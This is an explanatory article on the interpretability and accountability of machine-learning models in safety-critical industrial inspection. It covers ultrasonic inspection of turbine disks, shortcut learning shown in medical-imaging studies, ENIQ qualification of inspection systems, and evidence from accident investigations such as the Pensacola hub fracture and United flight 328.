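# Interpretability and accountability of machine learning in safety-critical industrial inspection

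## What does an industrial inspection decide, and where does machine learning enter?

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means examining a part for defects without damaging it. Airlines, engine makers, nuclear operators and pipeline companies use it to find cracks, pores and foreign particles before they cause a failure. Traditionally, a trained person looks at the resulting image or signal and decides what it means. Machine-learning models now do part of this work. Because a missed defect can kill people, industry and regulators want these models to be interpretable, meaning that people can understand why they give the outputs they do. They also want an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for each decision, which means justifying it and bearing its consequences.

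The main techniques rely on different physics. Ultrasonic testing sends high-frequency sound into a part and records the echoes. X-ray radiography records how much radiation gets through at each point, and computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. Eddy-current testing induces small currents near a metal surface and senses how a crack disturbs them. In fluorescent penetrant inspection, a glowing dye seeps into cracks that reach the surface. In thermography, a flash heats the part and an infrared camera records the result for an operator to read. BINDT's *Safran Engineering Services banks on its software suite* describes a robotic cell that does this for engine-housing parts. A borescope is a thin camera probe for looking inside an assembled engine.

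### One disk, from procedure to decision

A turbine disk is the metal wheel that carries the turbine blades of a jet engine. On 28 October 2016, a nickel-alloy disk in a Boeing 767 broke apart during the take-off run at Chicago O'Hare, and a fire followed. Cracks had started at a flaw left inside the metal by the melting process and had grown with each flight. US accident investigators concluded that the inspection procedures of the time would most likely not have detected the flaw, either at the factory or later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then worked with the engine industry on better procedures. One result, the Aerospace Industries Association's *In-Service Ultrasonic Inspections for Turbine Engine, Life-Limited Rotating Parts* (2026), sets out how to inspect a used disk.

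The procedure fixes the equipment and its settings in advance. In the recommended set-up, a single 5 MHz transducer under water sends a pulse into the disk and picks up the echo. In the hub, the thick ring around the central hole, the main stress runs around the circumference, so cracks form at right angles to it. Such a crack would reflect sound best if hit face-on, but the sound would have to travel around the ring inside the metal, which is impossible to arrange in an intact disk. The beam therefore enters at several oblique angles, both clockwise and counterclockwise, with separate scans for the first 25 mm of depth and roughly the next 25 mm.

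The operator then calibrates the instrument by scanning a block with artificial defects, usually holes drilled at known depths, and adjusting the amplification until the holes at all relevant depths give the same reading, 80% of full screen height. The size of the hole affects which defects the inspection can be relied on to find. For example, the FAA's *AC 33.70-3* (2023) contains a curve of the probability of detection (POD), the chance of finding a defect of a given size, for ultrasonic checks calibrated on a hole 1/64 inch (0.4 mm) across. Cracks differ from drilled holes, but there is no established method for making subsurface cracks of known size, so engineers have to infer how detectable cracks are from results on holes.

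The scan itself produces a map of echo strength. To judge a bright spot on it, the analyst draws one box around the spot and another around ordinary background, and computes a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{S - \mu}{P - \mu}$$

Here $S$ is the strongest echo in the signal box, $\mu$ is the average of the background and $P$ is the background's peak. In one trial on a titanium block, a hole 3/64 inch across and two inches down gave $S = 27.4$, $\mu = 5.86$ and $P = 14.6$, for a ratio of 2.46. The same hole gave 1.8 under a different beam. With a threshold of 2.5, the Association's own example, the first reading is borderline and the second is well below. If engineers lower the threshold, they get more false calls, which report a defect where there is none. If they raise it, they may see an echo that the rules do not let them reject.

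Real cracks were no easier to detect than drilled holes. Across four used disks in which inspectors had found cracks, no single beam angle picked up every indication. In one disk the echoes were visible but stayed below the amplitude threshold.

An indication is a signal that may or may not come from a real defect, so a strong echo starts an investigation. For newly forged disks, the Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Recommendations for Ultrasound Inspection of New-Make Turbine Engine, Life-Limited Rotating Parts* (2026) gives the order of steps. The analyst first rules out harmless causes such as the part's own geometry. If the echo sits among many others just below the threshold, the grain of the metal probably produced it. Higher-resolution scans follow, then other methods such as X-ray. Finally, someone may cut the part open and examine the metal under a microscope, which gives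 the surest answer but destroys the part.

An industrial inspection ends in a decision about a physical object. *Dance of the White Light Robots* (Norris, 2026) describes the surface inspection of turbine disks at GE Aerospace, where someone must decide for every anomaly, even a scratch or a smudge of corrosion, whether to accept, repair or reject the part. Sometimes a regulator orders the inspection. One of the rules that the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines, LLC Engines* (2024) superseded required an angled ultrasonic inspection of turbine disks in certain PW1100G engines, and replacement if necessary.

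ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) separates the analysis in the middle of this sequence into three tasks. (ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification, writes guidance for nuclear plants.) Detection determines whether there is a flaw and rules out false calls. Characterisation determines the type of flaw, including its orientation, whether it reaches the surface, and whether it is flat like a crack or has volume like a pore. Sizing measures the flaw so that engineers can calculate how it will develop. Someone reviewing that calculation may still find a sizing error, but the review usually won't reveal a missed flaw, because it was never characterised or sized.

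### Why one miss matters

Engineers time inspections using the principle of damage tolerance. They assume that a part may contain flaws, estimate how fast a crack would grow from them under service loads, and schedule the part's inspection or retirement before the crack reaches the critical size at which the part breaks. To catch the crack in time, an inspection must take place after the crack is large enough to find and before it reaches critical size.

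How serious a missed crack is depends on how many inspections fit into that window. If each inspection finds 90% of cracks of a given size, a single inspection misses 10 in 100, and two independent inspections both miss 1 in 100.

Inspectors have close to a single chance to find a flaw in an engine disk, because they can examine the whole disk only when a workshop has taken the engine completely apart. The Aerospace Industries Association recommends an ultrasonic inspection each time this happens. An industry survey found six nickel parts that had fractured in service because of melting flaws. Three had been to a workshop beforehand, but only one of those had been removed from the engine as a separate part. It already had a crack, which penetrant and eddy-current inspections of the nearest surfaces missed because it had not yet reached the surface. The manufacturer believes an ultrasonic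 inspection would certainly have caught it.

The cracks are also rare and small. Ultrasonic inspection of about 1,300 used disks made from powdered metal found four with cracks, after a third to a half of their approved life. The cracks measured roughly 0.014 to 0.8 square millimetres, and at least one would probably have grown to failure within the disk's lifetime. An analyst therefore looks at hundreds of sound disks for each cracked one. The work is tiring and strongly inclines the analyst to conclude that there is no crack, which makes using a machine appealing.

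### What a network learns from labelled scans

The signal-to-noise rule above fits on one line, so anyone can read it, dispute it, and work out its result for a given echo. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that is good at recognising patterns in images, learns its criteria from training data instead.

Developers start with labelled scans, some with flaws marked on them and others of sound material. The first layer of the network slides a small grid of numbers, called a kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the kernel's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a new image, called a feature map, which is bright wherever the local pattern resembles the kernel. For example, a kernel with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right responds to vertical edges. The next layer does the same with the feature maps,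 so its kernels respond to arrangements of edges, and later layers repeat the process. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values. The network finally outputs a score, for example between 0 for "sound" and 1 for "crack".

No engineer writes the numbers in the kernels. These weights start out more or less random. For each labelled scan the network produces a score, and a cost function $L$ measures how far the score lies from the label. A procedure called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight $w$, how $L$ would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost,

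$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many rounds the scores match the labels well. Developers then test the network on scans that it has not met before, because a network can fit its training data closely and still fail on new flaws, a fault known as overfitting.

A single layer that turns 256 feature maps into 256 new ones with 3-by-3 kernels has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights, and two such layers have more than a million. Training adjusts all the weights together, and the network distinguishes a crack from grain noise through their combined effect. An engineer can therefore print out every weight and still be unable to say which patterns the network classifies as a crack. Such a model is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it turns an input into an output. This opacity is not a result of trade secrecy, since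 it remains even with full access to the model's parameters.

The labels may also be unreliable. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne AI tools power safer, faster aerospace inspections* describes how the laboratory trained a network for composite aircraft parts on thousands of annotated ultrasonic scans from the manufacturer Spirit AeroSystems. The developers confirmed its accuracy by comparing its results with data that expert inspectors had already reviewed. This comparison shows that the network agrees with the inspectors, but it would not reveal errors that the inspectors share.

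Human analysis is partly opaque too. ENIQ concedes that experienced analysts use criteria that no procedure document can entirely describe. But conventional criteria also have a justification from physics, which lets engineers test a few worst-case flaws and argue that easier ones will be detected as well. The argument for a trained network has to rely much more on experiment. ENIQ expected the network's criteria to be "more obscure and challenging to accept" than an inspector's experience.

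Some models avoid the problem because their structure makes them interpretable. A decision tree, for example, sorts each case through a series of explicit questions, such as whether an echo is longer or deeper than a set value, and a reader can trace the path to any result. For an opaque model, people mostly use post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. The best-known kind is the heatmap, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that supposedly influenced the result. Such an explanation can be clear and persuasive and still misdescribe what the model computed, so having one does not make the model interpretable.

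### Who reads the data now

ENIQ distinguishes four ways of dividing the work between a human analyst and a model. The model can re-check data that the analyst has analysed independently. It can mark suspicious areas while the analyst still goes through everything. It can select the areas the analyst will review, in which case, ENIQ says, responsibility for the rest passes to the model. Or it can do the whole analysis alone. ENIQ wants qualification, the formal proof that an inspection system finds what it should, for all four, because even a supposedly independent second reading may sway the first reader.

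Three announcements from 2026 give an idea of current practice in engine factories and workshops. All come from the companies or repeat their claims, and none gives a miss rate.

- In January, Avio Aero's *AI-assisted Computed Tomography (CT) inspection in production for GE9X turbine blades* (2026) reported that a model now pre-reviews CT scans of 3D-printed turbine blades at the company's plant in Cameri, Italy. Inspectors used to go through the scans by hand. Certified operators now verify what the model flags and weed out false calls, so that good blades do not end up as scrap.
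- In June, ComNews' *ОДК внедрила ИИ для контроля лопаток двигателя ПД-8* (2026) covered two robotic stations at the Russian engine maker UEC-Saturn. A robot presents each polished compressor blade to a camera, and neural networks mark deviations from 40 microns upwards. This is a preliminary check, on six types of blade. The inspectors who used to examine every blade move to measuring geometry, tracing causes and verifying unusual cases.
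- In July, Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced that it was expanding its use of software that assists inspectors by analysing borescope video. The company has applied it to the V2500 engine and completed pilots on two others. The software adapts to inspectors' feedback over time.

Verifying the model's flags, as at Cameri, protects against false calls, but a different check is needed to catch defects the model never flagged.

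Machine learning also helps collect the data. GE Aerospace (2026) and its partner Waygate Technologies offer borescope templates that combine guided steps with AI assistance, so that inspectors get consistent views of the turbine blades. The robots that Norris describes scan a disk unattended, and a person then examines the screen and makes the decision.

On 3 June 2025 the Ringhals nuclear power station in Sweden became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*. The inspection covered the reactor's lid, which has 60 to 80 openings for metal tubes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), published by the research institute that co-developed the system, compares the data for one lid to a strip four miles long, on which the signs of a flaw might take up a quarter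 of an inch, or about one part in a million. The model screens all the data first, and in field trials it flagged about 3% on average. The analysts can open the full dataset, and at first they re-read all of it because they did not trust the model. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the plant relied on it from the start.

If analysts review only the data the model flags, around 97% of the data is examined by the model alone. The Ringhals model is also frozen, meaning that it no longer learns and always gives the same output for the same data. Qualification depends on this, and it avoids the lapses of a tired analyst at the end of a shift. But it also reduces the benefit of repeated inspections. A second analyst, or the same one on a better day, may notice what the first reading missed, whereas a frozen model will keep missing an identical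 signal until the crack has grown enough to change it.

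## Why is an opaque model hard to accept for safety-critical inspection?

If a model alone examines most of the data from a reactor lid, the plant needs good grounds for believing that it misses nothing. Critics of opaque models give four reasons why such grounds are hard to obtain: nobody can infer from the model's performance on tested flaws how it will perform on untested ones, the model may score well for the wrong reason, the test data lack some kinds of defect, and engineers can do little with a score that comes without an explanation. People often treat these arguments as one, but they differ in strength and call for different remedies.

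### From tested flaws to untested ones

An inspection procedure might have to find weld cracks 3 to 15 mm high, tilted by up to 20 degrees, at any depth down to 50 mm. No one can manufacture a test piece for every combination, so conventional qualification relies on physics. A small crack reflects less sound than a large one, a crack tilted away from the beam sends less of it back, and a deep crack's echo weakens on the way. Engineers therefore build a few test pieces with small, deep, badly tilted cracks. If the echoes from these exceed the detection threshold, the echoes from easier cracks should exceed it too. ENIQ calls the document that sets out this reasoning the technical justification.

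The argument works because the threshold turns a stronger echo into a more definite result. The physics of the echo still holds with a trained network, but training does not guarantee that a stronger echo gets a higher score. The network may score a 10 mm crack lower than a 3 mm crack if the larger crack produces a pattern of echoes that was rare in the training data. *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation* (Pyle, 2023), a thesis on sizing pipeline cracks, describes one possible failure, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same internal representation as a familiar one and the result looks far more certain than it should.

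ENIQ suggests keeping the physically difficult flaws in the trial and adding others that may be difficult for the model, such as types that were scarce in its training data. It also suggests including flaws smaller than the required size, to see how much margin the system has. This helps, but using scarcity in the training data to predict which flaws will be difficult is only a guess, and engineers cannot check it directly because the model is opaque.

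Still, a criterion that physics can justify may be inaccurate. Sizing a crack by the strength of its echo is easy to follow, but a slight change in the crack's angle alters the echo a lot. Another traditional method draws the smallest box around the part of the image within 6 decibels of the peak and takes the box's size as the crack's. Pyle's network sized cracks significantly more accurately than this box method because it used information that the method discards. A network without a physical justification needs more test flaws, but it does not necessarily perform worse.

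### Learning the laboratory instead of the crack

Testing on more flaws doesn't help if the test data contain the same coincidence as the training data. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 weld radiographs, half of them showing cracks. All the cracked welds come from one laboratory, which places a small lead letter in the corner of every image. The sound welds come from a factory that uses no letter. The developer trains a network on 800 images and keeps 200 for testing.

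A crack is a faint line that varies in length, direction and position, whereas the letter is sharp and always has the same shape. Weights that respond to the letter therefore lower the loss on every image at once. Soon the letter alone is enough to separate the two groups. The loss and its derivative with respect to each weight are then close to zero, so further training does little to teach the network what a crack looks like. The network classifies almost all of the 200 test images correctly because the letter separates those too.

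When the factory starts using the model on its own welds, no image has a letter, so the model passes every crack. At the laboratory, it would reject every sound weld. Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the defect. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If 90% of the cracked welds and 10% of the sound ones had the letter, a network that responded only to the letter would still be 90% accurate on equal numbers of each. Cropping out the letter removes that clue, but the two sites may also differ in film, exposure or image compression.

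### What happened in medicine

The best-documented cases come from medicine, where researchers can compare large image collections from several hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

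They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together gave these results on images that it had not met in training:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
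| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, a hospital network absent from training | 0.815 |

Strangely, the network did better on the mixture than on either part of it. In the mixture, knowing the hospital is already useful. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Take a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores the lungs altogether. If pairs from the same hospital count as coin tosses, its score is

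$$\text{AUC} \approx 0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. They also trained a network to tell the two hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image was a strong clue, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

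A further experiment tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. The researchers drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, kept the overall rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were split between them. As the difference in rates grew, the network scored higher on the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. With equal rates, it scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

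The original network had learned something about pneumonia. Its 0.815 in Indiana is about as good as its 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, so the 0.931 was the misleading score. The Indiana result is imprecise, however, because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and performance fell significantly at a new hospital in only three of five comparisons. Testing at a single site also does not protect against misleading scores. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they reviewed the images by hand.

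Models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays offer an example closer to the weld case. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated such a dataset, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it did well on held-back images from the same dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The same drop appeared with simpler networks, and when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

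To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made heatmaps, which often highlighted image corners and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The network's output is in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability of COVID-19. This output fell by 5.63 on the positive image and rose by 13.85 on the negative one. The rise multiplied the odds by about a million. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size on each image, at most four had a larger effect.

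Testing at a new hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. A network can also recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam at a new hospital too, and if either is correlated with the disease at both places, the external score will overstate how well the network detects disease. DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much these shortcuts contributed. There is also no record of harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

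Later work traced the problem mostly to the data. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models and found that the choice of architecture mattered much less than the choice of data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one particular shortcut, such as image sharpness. These networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that simply collecting more images does not reliably fix such problems, and recommends checking the data for them before development starts.

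Performance may also drop at a new site because the labels differ, so a drop doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a model did better on external images, and the researchers traced this to the human readers having agreed more often on those images' labels.

Similar problems can arise with cracks. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, compare two networks that locate the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how a metal surface deforms under load. The two made similar predictions. According to heatmaps, one relied on the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain artefacts, and the other on the stress field ahead of the tip, which fracture mechanics says should be informative.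 The researchers then added a second term to the cost function,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{exp}}$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $L_{\text{exp}}$ penalises a heatmap that departs from the stress field, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Networks trained in this way generalised better. The data came from laboratory experiments on materials and not from the inspection of parts in service, but the case shows that accuracy scores alone may not distinguish a sound basis from a fragile one.

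This argument has the best evidence of the four, but the shortcuts came from the way people had assembled the data, and opacity made them harder to notice. Zech and colleagues exposed theirs mainly by testing at another hospital. If a decision tree had used a letter in the corner, anyone could have seen the fault before the first test. This is part of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models from the start.

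### Flaws that no dataset contains

Developers would have less trouble with these problems if they had thousands of real cracks from many sources. At the rate found among used powdered-metal disks, a developer would have to inspect about 325,000 disks to find 1,000 cracked ones. Failure data for maintenance models is also scarce, because companies usually repair a machine before it fails and so have few complete records of a failure (Hamilton and Ali, 2025, *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*).

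Developers therefore simulate flaws or manufacture them. Pyle trained a network on 14,343 simulated sets of ultrasonic images of cracks 1 to 5 mm long. Its typical sizing error was 0.095 mm on further simulated cracks and 0.63 mm, more than six times as large, on physical flaws in steel plate. The physical flaws were straight slots 0.3 mm wide, simpler in shape and texture than most cracks in a working pipeline, so the experiment did not test how accurately the network sizes real cracks. In a related experiment, adding four physical flaws to the training data reduced the spread of the errors by up to 17%.

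An average score can also hide a kind of flaw that the model never finds. If 1 flaw in 100 is of this kind, a test with 100 randomly chosen flaws will include none of them with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the test includes one, the model would still find 99 out of 100, which looks excellent. In practice, test flaws are not even a random sample, because people can only manufacture the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

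ENIQ recommends watching the rate of false calls for an early warning that the data no longer resemble the training data. An inspection offers far more opportunities for a false call than for a miss, so false calls should increase first. That should work for a change that affects all the data, such as a worn probe, but an unusual crack in otherwise ordinary data would not raise the rate.

The shortage of real flaws also affects written procedures and human inspectors, so it isn't an objection to opaque models alone. Opacity makes the shortage harder to deal with. When a criterion is explicit, an engineer can often work out how an untested kind of crack would affect it. An experienced inspector can also report that a signal looks odd without knowing what it is. An ordinary network gives a score whether or not its training data included anything similar, though developers can add a warning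 for unfamiliar data. Pyle did this by training several networks separately and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

### What an engineer can do with a score

If a network gives an indication a score of 0.93, the analyst can't tell whether the score depends on the echo itself, a reflection from the weld's shape or something at the edge of the image. With the signal-to-noise rule, an analyst who doubts a ratio of 2.46 can redraw the box around the background and recalculate. An engineer who decides the threshold is too high can lower it and work out exactly which past indications would now count. Correcting a network usually means retraining it, which can change any of the weights. A fix for one type of crack may therefore alter the results for others, and the plant then has to qualify the new version.

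A model's confidence score may also be misleading. Zech and colleagues checked the calibration of their networks, which is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They measured it with a slope that would ideally be 1. When they moved networks between hospitals, the slope ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, so the same score could represent very different risks at different hospitals.

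Hamilton and Ali propose combining networks with explicit rules. If an output violates a rule, engineers have something specific to investigate, and auditors have a record of the rules that led to a decision. This recommendation comes from a literature review, so it still needs testing in inspection work.

The lack of reasons matters more when the model flags nothing than when it flags an area. An analyst can check a flagged area by opening the original signal and judging it by the usual physical criteria, without knowing why the model flagged it. If nothing is flagged, the analyst has no particular place to look. The objection to an opaque model is therefore strongest for the data that people no longer examine, where an explanation would also be hardest to give. A heatmap can point to a suspected crack, but it is much less clear what a heatmap should highlight in a scan that the model classifies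 as sound.

### Human inspectors are opaque too

Real inspectors often fall short of the analyst assumed so far, who applies clear criteria consistently. In 1997 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) started the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI). Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, report its first trial, in which 20 qualified ultrasonic operators with 5 to 25 years' experience inspected the same test pieces. On a simple straight weld, detection rates were 95 to 100% for each flaw. Across 20 flaws in pieces of varying difficulty, the three best operators found 14 and the worst found 6. The operators also sized flaws poorly. For each extra millimetre of true flaw height, the height they reported rose by only about a quarter of a millimetre on average.

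The test pieces also included a scrapped steam boiler. Three operators gave very similar reports on it, which agreed well with what the researchers found when they cut the boiler open. One of the three knew this type of boiler well, but age, years of experience and qualifications did not set the three apart from the other operators. BINDT's *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry* reports that a second trial tried to measure the benefit of better procedures and training, but the differences between operators were large enough to hide it. The third trial, summarised in HSE's *RR617 Programme for the assessment of NDT in industry. PANI 3*, therefore studied the operators themselves, including how they made decisions and whether ability tests or personality scales predicted their performance.

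Good inspectors may not follow the written criteria either. In the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Operator performance in non-destructive testing*, 16 operators looked for cracks implanted in four test pieces. Performance was better among those who had a positive attitude to the procedure but trusted their gut feeling over it when the two disagreed. The sample is too small to settle the matter.

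Inspectors still play an important part when machines move the probe and record the data. Bertovic (2018), in *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT*, notes that people believe this automation has made inspection more reliable, although its risks were unknown. For example, Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, report that the original examinations at two US plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, missed flaws that were clearly visible when people later reviewed the recorded data.

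These findings undermine any rule that inspection decisions must rest only on reasoning that can be fully explained. Industry already accepts experts who can't fully explain their judgements if they pass practical trials, which is one reason some people think validated accuracy should be enough for a model too. But the PANI results don't show that a model would have done better. The trial tested manual ultrasonic inspection in the 1990s and included no neural networks, and the investigators chose some of the flaws to be difficult.

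Human errors also vary more between inspections than a frozen model's do, which matters for safety. Bainbridge and McGrath suggest several independent inspections for complicated shapes. The gain would be smaller than if the inspectors' errors were unrelated, because they find some of the same things difficult. In the PANI trial, two of the flaws were found by every operator, while three others were found by only one operator each. Repeating an inspection with the same frozen model gives no gain, and if twenty plants use that model, all twenty miss the same kinds of flaw.

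An inspector can also explain a decision when asked. An explanation such as "I took that echo for the root of the weld" may not be the whole truth, but a colleague can check it against the drawing and correct the inspector if it is wrong. An inspector who knows what a weld is would be very unlikely to decide that one is cracked because of a letter in the corner of the image.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what?

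Several people may ask why a model passed a part, and they need different answers.

- The developer wants to find faults before anyone relies on the model. This takes many cases, since a model can appear to behave well on a handful of images, as Janizek told the Allen School. The explanation can be technical and take weeks to produce, as long as it reveals things like the corner letter.
- The inspector has one indication on the screen and limited time, and has to decide whether to accept the model's result. A general description of the network is of little use here. It helps more to know which part of the signal mattered, so that the inspector can compare it with the part's geometry and the raw data.
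- The regulator, or the body that carries out the qualification, has to approve the model for parts that nobody has inspected yet. ENIQ asks for enough detail about the algorithm to assess how it might fail, and enough about the dataset to judge whether it is adequate. An account of a single result says little about either.
- The investigator starts with a broken part and works back to the inspection that passed it. This requires the original data, the exact version and settings of the model, and a record of what the analyst saw and did. Running a frozen model again confirms what it did but leaves open why.
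- The injured party, or the family, has to prove that somebody's fault caused the harm. They usually have no access to the model, and the companies they are suing may hold all the records. They need an explanation that a court can follow and that an independent expert can check without having to take the developer's word for it.

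## Who answers for an inspection result that a model helped produce?

The inspection industry settled who is responsible for each part of the work long before machine learning. Under ISO 9712, the general international standard, an independent body examines and certifies inspectors. In aerospace, the employer certifies them under the European standard EN 4179 or its American counterpart, NAS 410. All three standards distinguish three levels. Roughly, Level 1 inspectors carry out tests under instructions, Level 2 inspectors also interpret the results, and Level 3 specialists approve procedures and oversee the others.

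The inspector follows a written procedure and records the result on a document that accompanies the part. An authorised person then formally accepts the result in writing, which is called sign-off. The employer usually needs an authority's approval to do the work and has to keep the records. Nuclear plants also use a qualification body, which assesses the inspection before anyone relies on it. The fifth issue of ENIQ's general methodology (ENIQ, 2026) lists the qualification of equipment and procedures separately from that of personnel.

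A model does part of the inspector's work without being certified as an inspector. ENIQ treats a frozen model like any other versioned software, so it counts as part of the equipment and procedure. When a model takes over detection, the inspector's certificate is no longer much evidence of how well detection is done, so that assurance has to come from approving the procedure.

### A crack that a certified inspector passed

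On 6 July 1996 the left engine of a Delta Air Lines MD-88 broke apart early in the take-off run at Pensacola, Florida. The fan hub, a titanium disk holding 34 blades, had fractured, and debris killed two passengers seated beside the engine. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, available online as NTSB (2022), traces the crack to a hole that the manufacturer, Volvo, drilled in 1989. The drill had overheated the metal and left it brittle. A Volvo inspector noted "manufacturing marks" in the hole, but they matched none of the inspectors' six reference pictures of defects, and the hub passed inspection.

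Delta could also have found the crack on 27 October 1995, 1,142 flights before the accident, when it inspected the hub with fluorescent penetrant. The NTSB worked out the crack's size on that day from the fine lines it had left on the fracture surface as it grew, roughly one per flight. The crack was about 12 mm long on the rear face of the hub and extended 23 mm along the wall of the hole. Penetrant inspection can reliably find cracks of about 2.5 mm, and the FAA put the chance of detecting this one at more than 95%.

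The inspector's decision was much harder to reconstruct because he could not remember the hub. The investigators could only ask about his usual routine and watch colleagues inspect a similar hub. He testified that shining a lamp into holes three inches long was "not a very good inspection technique". He was a Level I inspector under an airline-industry guideline, with 20 hours of classroom teaching and 80 hours of on-the-job training, and this entitled him to accept a part without a supervisor's signature. He had passed an eye test three months earlier, and his foreman called him capable.

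That left two explanations. Water left in the crack after cleaning may have kept the dye out, so that the crack never glowed. Delta dried its parts by heating them in hot water, and workers judged by feel whether a part was warm enough. Or the crack glowed and the inspector overlooked or dismissed it. He may have lost his place after an interruption. He could not recall ever finding a crack in a hub of this type, so in his experience every indication on one had been a false alarm. A laboratory looked for traces of dye on the fracture, which might have settled the question, but the dye Delta used at the time had no distinctive ingredient.

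The NTSB found that the hub fractured because the airline's penetrant inspection process failed to detect a detectable crack (quoted in Flight Safety Foundation, 1998). Too little redundancy in the inspection programme contributed. The NTSB did not name the inspector as the cause, which fits the evidence, because investigators had found weaknesses at several stages but could not tell which one had mattered. For example, Delta required inspection within two hours of applying the powder that draws out the dye, but nobody logged the time.

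Afterwards, Delta wrote instructions for specific parts, recorded the developing times on a board, and required inspectors to pass written and practical tests to renew their certification. Pratt & Whitney, which had designed the engine, added four pictures of defects to the set used at manufacture. The NTSB also asked the FAA to require a way to mark which areas of a part an inspector has finished.

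### What investigators would need if a model had read the data

A penetrant inspection of this kind leaves no image, so nobody could recheck what the Delta inspector had seen. Investigators had much more evidence when a fan blade broke on United Airlines flight 328 near Denver on 20 February 2021. Pratt & Whitney had inspected the blade in 2016 by thermal acoustic imaging, in which sound makes the faces of a crack rub together and a camera picks up the heat. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, software had identified two faint indications very close to where the crack that broke the blade began. The inspector classed them as "extraneous", probably camera noise or loose grit. The procedure required either a second test or a team review for such indications, and the NTSB found no record of either.

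The stored images and the note therefore showed that the software had picked up a signal and that a person had rejected it. Without them, investigators might have concluded that the method couldn't detect the crack. The NTSB does not describe the software as machine learning, but an investigation into a model's miss would need the same kind of evidence, plus the model's exact version and settings. If the software adapts to feedback, as Pratt & Whitney's borescope software does, the company doing the inspection would need to save a copy of the software's state each time. The company also has to store the input exactly as the model received it, after any filtering, because neither a person nor a model could have found the crack if the probe had lost contact with the metal, just as no inspector could have seen a crack that the dye had not entered. The stored output should include scores too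 low to trigger an alert, and the analyst's record should show which areas they opened and why they rejected each indication.

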